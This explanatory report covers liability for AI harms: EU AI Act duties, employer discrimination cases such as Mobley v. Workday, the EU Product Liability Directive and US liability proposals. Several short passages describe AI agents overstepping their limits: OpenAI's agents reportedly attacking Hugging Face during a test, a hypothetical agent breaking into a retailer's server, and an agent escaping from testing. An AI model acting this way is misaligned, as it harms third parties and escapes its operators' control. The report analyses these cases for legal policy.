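The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It therefore delays the duties of the software firm and the bank, as well as the rules on cooperation in Article 25.

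The delay came partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone the requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, since a small firm would otherwise have to guess what that means, but a much weaker reason to postpone the duties to keep logs, appoint a competent overseer and tell applicants about the tool, because a bank could carry out those duties without any standard.

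### The gap before December 2027

From August 2026, the Commission can fine the model's provider for poor documentation, but for the next 16 months the AI Act does not require the software firm to act on the information in it. If the provider warns that the model handles irregular incomes badly, the firm can ignore the warning without breaking the high-risk rules. During this period, the provider also has no duty under Article 25 to give the firm more specific help.

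Starting with the models makes some sense, because system builders need the documentation to meet their own duties. Schnurr reports that builders are already asking suppliers about the high-risk rules. But providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, which could leave a firm using one only four months to study the documents, test its tool and correct any faults before its own duties begin. Starting with the models also does little for applicants in the meantime, because the postponed duties are the ones that deal directly with how a bank treats them.

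Other laws fill part of the gap. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that produces such a score therefore cannot leave all the responsibility to the lender. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Neither law requires the software firm to put its tool through the AI Act's conformity assessment.

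For some tools, the gap may last much longer. The Act applies its high-risk rules to systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. That date was originally 2 August 2026 and appears to have moved with the new deadlines. If so, a loan tool first sold in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years, while an almost identical one first sold a month later would have to comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, but a private bank's loan tool has none.

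## What must employers answer for when they use AI on applicants and staff?

Employers answer for discrimination in hiring and at work even when an AI tool they bought and cannot inspect causes it. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will also require them to supervise such tools and tell applicants and staff about them. In the United States, a federal court has allowed job applicants to sue a tool's vendor as the employers' agent, but most state and city rules still place the main duties on the employer.

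### Why employers are the hardest case

Employers, like other deployers, usually cannot inspect the model behind an AI tool, but they must also comply with discrimination law, which covers the results of their decisions as well as their intentions. In US law, a practice that looks neutral but rejects one protected group much more often than others can be unlawful "disparate impact" unless the employer can justify it. Indirect discrimination in EU law is much the same. AI is more likely to cause this kind of discrimination than the deliberate kind, because few employers would tell a tool to reject older people, and an employer can commit it without knowing.

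Employers cannot defend a discrimination claim by saying they bought the AI tool from another company. The US Supreme Court observed in 1978 that employers cannot avoid responsibility by delegating discriminatory programmes to other companies. Since October 2026, Connecticut has expressly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but it may change little, because courts were already unlikely to accept that defence.

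### EU rules for the workplace

Annex III of the AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk if they target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers tools for managing staff, including those that help decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. Software that gives the best shifts to a delivery company's fastest riders is therefore high-risk, but a rota program that only matches shifts to when people are available probably is not.

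Article 26(7), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. The employer must also inform job applicants. Neither duty gives anyone a veto, but Article 2(11) lets member states protect workers better, and some do. In Germany, a works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors staff's behaviour or performance.

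Most private employers do not have to assess an AI tool's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires this assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses AI to rank 50,000 applicants does not have to do one, though data protection law may still require it to assess the risks to their personal data.

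Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job interviews but limit it to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. On that reading, the ban covers a video tool that rates candidates' enthusiasm from their expressions, but not software that looks for anger in staff emails.

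Employers must also support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The original Article 4 required them to ensure "a sufficient level" of it as far as they could. Since the Digital Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. National authorities have supervised this duty since 2 August 2026, according to MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026). Under the new wording, it is hard to show that an employer has breached the duty if it has given its staff some relevant training.

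### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job with the same requirements as the contract role he already held at that company.

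Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided which claims could proceed.

| Claim | Decision in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability, with Workday as the employers' agent | Could proceed |
| Discrimination by Workday as an employment agency | Dismissed, because Workday allegedly screened applicants but did not find them for employers |
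| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed, because knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it |
| Helping employers to discriminate, under California law | Dismissed with permission to amend, because Mobley had not identified an employer that discriminated |

The ruling on agency matters most for vendors. Federal discrimination laws include an employer's agents in their definition of "employer", and Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether software or a person performs the function. Otherwise, an outside recruiter could escape discrimination law by selling employers a program that made the same choices.

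Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination in this hypothetical unless the vendor could be.

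Most software companies would not count as agents under this test. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At that stage the court had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

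The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws on job discrimination, had supported Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency guidance the EEOC had relied on was later deleted, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue, though they can expect less federal help.

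### From one applicant to 15,000

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) provisionally let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. The action covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday objected that employers configured its tools differently and that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that their claims all raised the same central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants, and that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice of the case.

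Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations. Its only direct effect is to let the court notify people who may want to join. Workday could ask Lin to reverse it once the parties had exchanged evidence.

Workday also tried to end the age claim by arguing in January 2026 that the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts outside California agree. Lin had reached the opposite view in 2024, and the claim was still pending in November 2026, but a higher court could still disagree with Lin.

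In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday could also be liable under California's discrimination law to people outside the state who applied for jobs that were also outside it, because the company had allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Insurance Journal, 2026). If the ruling stands, any screening company based in California could face claims under state law from applicants anywhere.

By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs had asked to represent wider classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the collective. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that employers made every decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

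Workday also points out that plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are fair, because most job applications fail anyway and most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants passed at employers that used each feature. Nobody has done this. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The plaintiffs cannot win the age claim without showing a difference in pass rates, so the missing data may decide the case.

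### How states and New York City divide the duties

State and city laws divide the work between the toolmaker and the employer in quite different ways.

| Law | Toolmaker | Employer | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Inform users about the tool and keep records | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, allow correction and human review, keep records | The attorney general only |
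| California, employment regulations, since October 2025 | Can be liable as an agent if it screens for an employer | Avoid discrimination; keep records for four years | The state and applicants or staff |
| Illinois, HB 3773, since January 2026 | No specific duties | Avoid discriminatory AI; give notice of its use | The state and applicants or staff |
| New York City, Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | No direct duties | Obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, notify candidates | Mainly the city |

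Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their tools' impact every year. The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including employment decisions.

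An employer must warn people before using such a tool and explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, according to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*. These rights help someone who suspects a mistake in their own file. They are much less useful for finding bias, since an explanation of one rejection does not show whether the tool rejects older people more often. The yearly assessments that the repealed law would have required might have shown this. That law would also have required developers to tell deployers about known discrimination risks, a duty that Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists among those the new law replaces.

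Companies may still test for bias. Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers and deployers also cannot use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that this rule may motivate them to keep the safeguards the state no longer requires.

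California instead applied its existing discrimination law to AI. Its regulations define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does the work. That is close to Lin's reasoning in Mobley. The regulations do not require bias tests, but in a lawsuit the quality of an employer's tests, or the lack of any, is relevant evidence, so employers have good reason to test their tools and act on the results.

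Illinois places the duties on the employer, who must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect or use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

### What audits found about New York City's law

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It doesn't require a comparison by age or disability, so a tool could pass while rejecting most applicants over 50.

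Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

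The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline went to the wrong place, and the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they deter few employers if the city rarely looks for violations. Relying on complaints also works poorly for hiring, since applicants often do not know that a tool has assessed them.

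### A CV tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose a retailer screens 1,000 CVs with a vendor's tool built on another company's general-purpose model. The tool passes 180 of the 600 applicants under 40 and 72 of the 400 who are 40 or older.

pass rate under 40: 180 / 600 = 30%

pass rate at 40 and over: 72 / 400 = 18%

impact ratio: 18% / 30% = 0.6

A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. With this many applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. But the gap could have a legitimate cause, such as fewer older applicants holding a certificate the job requires.

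The retailer can test for this without seeing inside the tool. It can submit pairs of CVs that show the same qualifications and relevant experience and differ only in their dates, so that one candidate appears to be 30 and the other 55. If the older candidate regularly scores lower, the tool is reacting to age or to something closely linked to it. Hiding graduation years might help, though a long list of jobs also reveals a person's age.

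| Company | How it could detect the problem | How it could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Compare pass rates by age; submit paired CVs | Stop using the tool, change its settings or have people read the rejected CVs |
| Vendor | Pool results from many employers; test the finished tool | Change the instructions, hide dates or retrain the tool |
| Model developer | Test the model on paired CVs, without seeing who gets interviews | Train the model to ignore age |

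In the EU, an older applicant would normally sue the retailer under national law on age discrimination. Once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard to get because an individual applicant cannot see the pass rates. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. If the retailer could not justify the tool's effect, it would owe whatever remedy national law provides.

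The AI Act adds duties for the retailer and the vendor from December 2027. Regulators could penalise the vendor for inadequate bias testing, but a fine would not compensate the applicant. As with the loan tool, the model's developer would probably have broken no rule. Testing for age bias is legally easier in the EU than testing for racial bias, because dates of birth are ordinary personal data. Data on race are a special category under data protection law, and Article 4a of the Act permits their use for bias testing only under strict conditions.

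In California, the applicant could sue both the retailer and the vendor. The vendor may be liable as the retailer's agent because it screens applicants on the retailer's behalf. The vendor might respond that the retailer chose the settings, for example by excluding anyone with more than 15 years' experience. That would strengthen the case against the retailer, and might clear the vendor if the tool only applied the retailer's rule. The model's developer would be harder to hold liable. Although its model plays a larger part in the decision than a spreadsheet does, the retailer delegated screening to the vendor, not to the developer.

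### Staff who use chatbots without approval

Employers can also face these claims over tools they never chose. Suppose one of the retailer's recruiters pastes 60 CVs into a personal chatbot account, against company policy, and invites the ten applicants it ranks highest. If the ranking disadvantages older applicants, they can bring a discrimination claim against the retailer, just as they could if the recruiter had chosen without the chatbot. The retailer would probably have no vendor to share the liability, because it delegated nothing to the chatbot's developer. It would also have no bias tests to show a Californian court, and perhaps no record of what the recruiter asked.

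In the EU, the recruiter has also sent applicants' personal data to an outside company without the retailer's permission. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid paying damages under data protection law merely by showing that someone under its authority ignored instructions. A written ban on chatbots therefore does not by itself protect the retailer from having to pay damages.

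It is less certain whether the AI Act's duties for deployers apply to the retailer. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system "under its authority", which may not cover forbidden use on a private account. The argument against applying the duties is weaker if managers know about the use and accept the results, because the retailer then benefits from a practice it has chosen to tolerate.

Using AI for client work is usually not high-risk under the Act, but the employer can still be responsible for mistakes and leaks. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after a court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The same year, engineers at Samsung reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. If the code had belonged to a client, Samsung could have been in breach of contract even if the chatbot's answers were correct.

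An employer has more control if it offers staff an approved chatbot that keeps logs, and forbids its use for ranking applicants unless someone has tested it for bias. Training can then cover the tasks staff use AI for. This would also help the employer show it has met the AI Act's literacy duty, which covers everyday chatbots as well as high-risk systems.

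## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

The business that used an AI system usually has to pay if it was careless or broke a promise to the victim. The companies that made the system or its model may have to pay if their product was defective. A revised EU directive makes claims against them easier for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but it covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data. Contracts and insurance can shift the cost between companies.

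### Fines, negligence and strict liability

A company that breaches its regulatory duties under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 may have to pay a fine to the government. Civil liability instead requires a company to compensate the person it harmed. A regulator can fine a provider for missing documents even if nobody was hurt, and a company that followed every rule can still owe a victim damages.

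Suppose a company that rents out holiday flats uses an AI system to control the heating. A software firm built the system on another company's general-purpose model. One night the system turns on an electric heater with clothes drying on it, starting a fire that injures a guest. The guest's medical costs and lost income come to €290,000, and the fire destroys belongings worth another €10,000.

The guest could sue any of the three companies for negligence, but would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the fire. An expert might have to show which tests a careful developer would have run and that those tests would have revealed the fault. This is hard to do from outside the company.

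Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay if the injured person proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, even if the manufacturer was careful and tested the product thoroughly. A product can be involved in an accident without being defective, and in that case the manufacturer is not strictly liable.

If several companies are jointly and severally liable, the guest can collect the full €300,000 from any one of them. That company can then recover the others' shares from them, which lawyers call recourse. If one of the companies is bankrupt, the others, not the guest, bear its share.

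### Software as a product, and the model as a component

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers, and it treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

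Information is not a product under EU product liability law. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper defective. A chatbot that gives the same advice is harder to classify, because the chatbot is software but its answer is information. This problem does not arise with a heating system that starts a fire, because the system causes the harm by acting.

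The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but a model inside a heating system probably qualifies as a component, because the definition includes any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product. The model's developer is then liable if the model was defective and made the whole system defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, for example because the software firm let the model control heaters without a temperature limit.

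The software firm is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work, so it cannot defeat the guest's claim by blaming the model's developer. The guest does not have to find out which of them made the mistake.

Many model developers are outside the EU, where an injured person may struggle to enforce a judgment. The injured person can then also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The definition of a representative seems broad enough to include those that non-EU model providers must appoint under the AI Act, so anyone who takes on that role may also be liable for injuries.

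The rental company is not a manufacturer, and the directive does not make it liable merely for using the system. That would change if it put its own brand on the system or substantially modified it.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee, and must create a new hazard or increase the risk.

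This test may cover modifiers that the AI Act does not. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far too little compute to meet the AI Act's one-third criterion. But if a firm sells the stripped model and the missing safeguards lead to an injury, the firm could be treated as the manufacturer because it increased the risk. The firm can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This may be impossible for a neural network, since fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the new training data.

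A manufacturer can also be liable for defects introduced by its own updates. Normally a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market, but this defence does not apply to software that remains under its control. If the model's developer updates the model in March and the fire happens in April, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe in January.

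### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse of the product, what other products people are likely to use with it, and whether it can learn after sale. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not by itself protect the software firm.

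The European Parliament and Council add in the recitals that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This is in some tension with the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A developer might argue that no known test would have revealed why its model turned on the heater. The guest could answer that everyone knows such models behave unpredictably, so the defect was giving one control of a heater. The guest's argument seems better, but the courts have not yet decided the question.

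Who pays may also depend on the country, because the directive lets member states remove this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for most products.

### Evidence and presumptions

The guest still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways.

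Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them.

This duty covers only evidence that a defendant has. If the guest sues only the software firm, the firm cannot hand over test results that the model's developer never gave it. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties, which here include the developer, to national law. A claimant who suspects that the model caused the harm therefore has good reason to sue its developer too.

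Courts must also presume certain facts, though the defendant can rebut them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as it should have | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
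| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these presumptions could matter most for AI. The recitals cite having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording. This might help claimants there, but it might also break EU law, since the directive generally forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

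The presumption that a product is defective if it breaches safety rules will help claimants less at first, because the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Once they apply, a high-risk AI system that keeps no logs would breach the Act, and the court would presume a defect. Until then, claimants have to rely on other safety laws.

### Who and what the directive leaves out

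Only natural persons can claim, and only for some losses. The fire and two examples from other settings show where the limits lie.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The guest's injuries, lost income and medically recognised trauma | Yes |
| The guest's private photos, if there is no backup | Yes |
| A laptop that the guest used both privately and for work | Yes |
| Work files on that laptop | No |
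| The rental company's furniture and lost bookings | No |
| Money that an AI agent spends by mistake | No |
| A job or loan that an AI system wrongly denies someone | No |

The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it leaves out much of the harm AI systems now cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. Under the directive, a company that sells such an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer money. To recover that money, the customer has to rely on contract law or another national rule.

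The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. It is less clear whether the directive applies when a large company gives away a model's weights. It covers free products only if supplying them is part of a commercial activity, and a company might release weights for research, for publicity or to attract customers to its paid services.

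A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Using a product in the EU for business can count as putting it into service, even if the manufacturer made it for its own use. But a developer that tests an unreleased model in California has done neither, so a European injured by an agent that escaped from the test would probably have no claim under the directive.

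### How many countries are ready

A directive has little effect on private companies until member states transpose it (write it into national law), which they must do by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer.

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Transposition complete | 3 |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps, but no published draft | 7 |
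| No known public progress | 5 |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number of countries that have done so has probably risen. France and Ireland had not published a draft, and Spain had made no known progress.

If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Both routes are slower and less certain than a product liability claim.

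The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original date of 9 December, which has since been corrected. A model already on sale stays under the old rules unless it is substantially modified, in which case it counts as a new product. A large update in 2027 could therefore bring an older AI system under the new rules. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects that court decisions will take some time to clarify how the rules work in practice.

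### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal covered deployers as well as providers, and any kind of harm for which national law allows compensation, including discrimination.

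The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

Claims against deployers are the main gap. If the guest sues the rental company for ignoring reports that the heating behaved strangely, national law decides what the guest must prove and which documents the company must disclose. The guest at least has a contract with the rental company, which a visitor in the flat next door would not have. Other EU laws help with some kinds of harm. Discrimination law can shift the burden of proof to an employer, and data protection law gives its own right to compensation.

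In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this gap with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act. The Parliament debated the matter in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari said that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kokalari's answer does not address compensation for victims, because the AI Act provides for fines, not damages.

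Reviving the old proposal would not give its supporters everything they want. It required victims to prove fault, whereas the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants AI companies to be liable for their products without proof of fault, like the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development, which would close the gap for unreleased models.

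### Two North American cases

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how ordinary negligence law can apply to a deployer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

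Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most companies that let a chatbot answer customers. Moffatt did not sue the chatbot's supplier, so the tribunal did not decide how the two companies would share the cost.

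Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to accept this at that stage.

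Garcia also alleged that the underlying model had originated at Google and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating it into the app. On that basis, Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier to proceed. This is a limited precedent for other model developers, because many of them only give customers access to a model and have no part in designing the app.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. In June 2026, a federal judge widened the claims against another AI vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*, but that case depends on discrimination law and gives little guidance on defective products.

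Having to prove fault can be a serious obstacle for claimants. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the host had not shown that the company was negligent. The warnings helped OpenAI under a fault-based rule, but under the EU directive they would not make a defective product safe.

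### Proposals to make developers liable

American proposals differ on whether the victim would have to prove carelessness. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A Senate draft also contains a duty of care, but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

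The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. Senators introduced it as S.2937 in September 2025 (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. A claimant could show that a design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative, such as a version of a chatbot that ends conversations about suicide and gives the user a helpline number.

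Two newer proposals focus on third parties, who never chose to use the AI system. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs emphasised civil penalties, which go to the government, when it announced the SAFE AI Act. The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

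A rule on unintended actions would have made a difference to a victim like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. Under negligence law, the victim must prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate. If the new rule imposed liability without fault, the victim would need to prove only that the model attacked it, that nobody intended the attack, and how much the attack cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

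### Objections to developer liability

Critics argue that liability would slow innovation. A developer receives only part of its model's benefit to society, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold products that do more good than harm. Small developers might be unable to buy insurance. Such arguments influence legislators. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislature dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

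Supporters can reply that the harm costs the same whoever pays, and that without liability the victim pays. The objection is also weaker for third parties than for customers. A customer can compare products, negotiate a contract or do without AI, but the owner of a hacked server has no such choice. Limiting strict liability to harm suffered by third parties would therefore protect the people who most need it and leave developers and customers free to share other risks by agreement.

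Causation is harder to settle when several parties contribute to the harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect a retailer's prices, and the agent breaks into the retailer's server. The developer trained the model, a software firm gave it hacking tools by mistake, and the user told it to "do whatever it takes". Joint and several liability would let the retailer recover its losses and leave the liable parties to argue about their shares afterwards. But a law on unintended actions must still specify whose intention counts. If a user's reckless instruction made the break-in "intended", the developer would escape liability. If only the developer's intention counted, the developer might have to pay even when a criminal had ordered the attack.

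The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix downloaded copies or charge each user for the risk. Strict liability for everything that others do with the weights could end open releases by any company with assets to lose. A law could reduce this problem by making the original developer liable only for faults present at release, and modifiers liable for what they changed. The EU directive does roughly this. This approach does not fully settle who is liable when safeguards can be removed in minutes, because the weakness could be seen as either a fault in the original model or the modifier's doing.

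ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) weighs several approaches to harm from autonomous agents and calls for more work on combining them. A combination makes sense because liability applies only after harm has occurred, and victims can recover money only if they can identify a company that has enough to pay them.

### How contracts move the cost

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered many business customers indemnities against copyright claims over their models' output, if the customers meet conditions such as leaving safety filters on. These indemnities would not cover a software firm against a claim for burns, or an employer against a claim for age discrimination.

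A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. Suppliers often set it at the fees paid over the past 12 months, which may be a small fraction of the harm. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have limited its liability to that amount or $100, whichever is higher.

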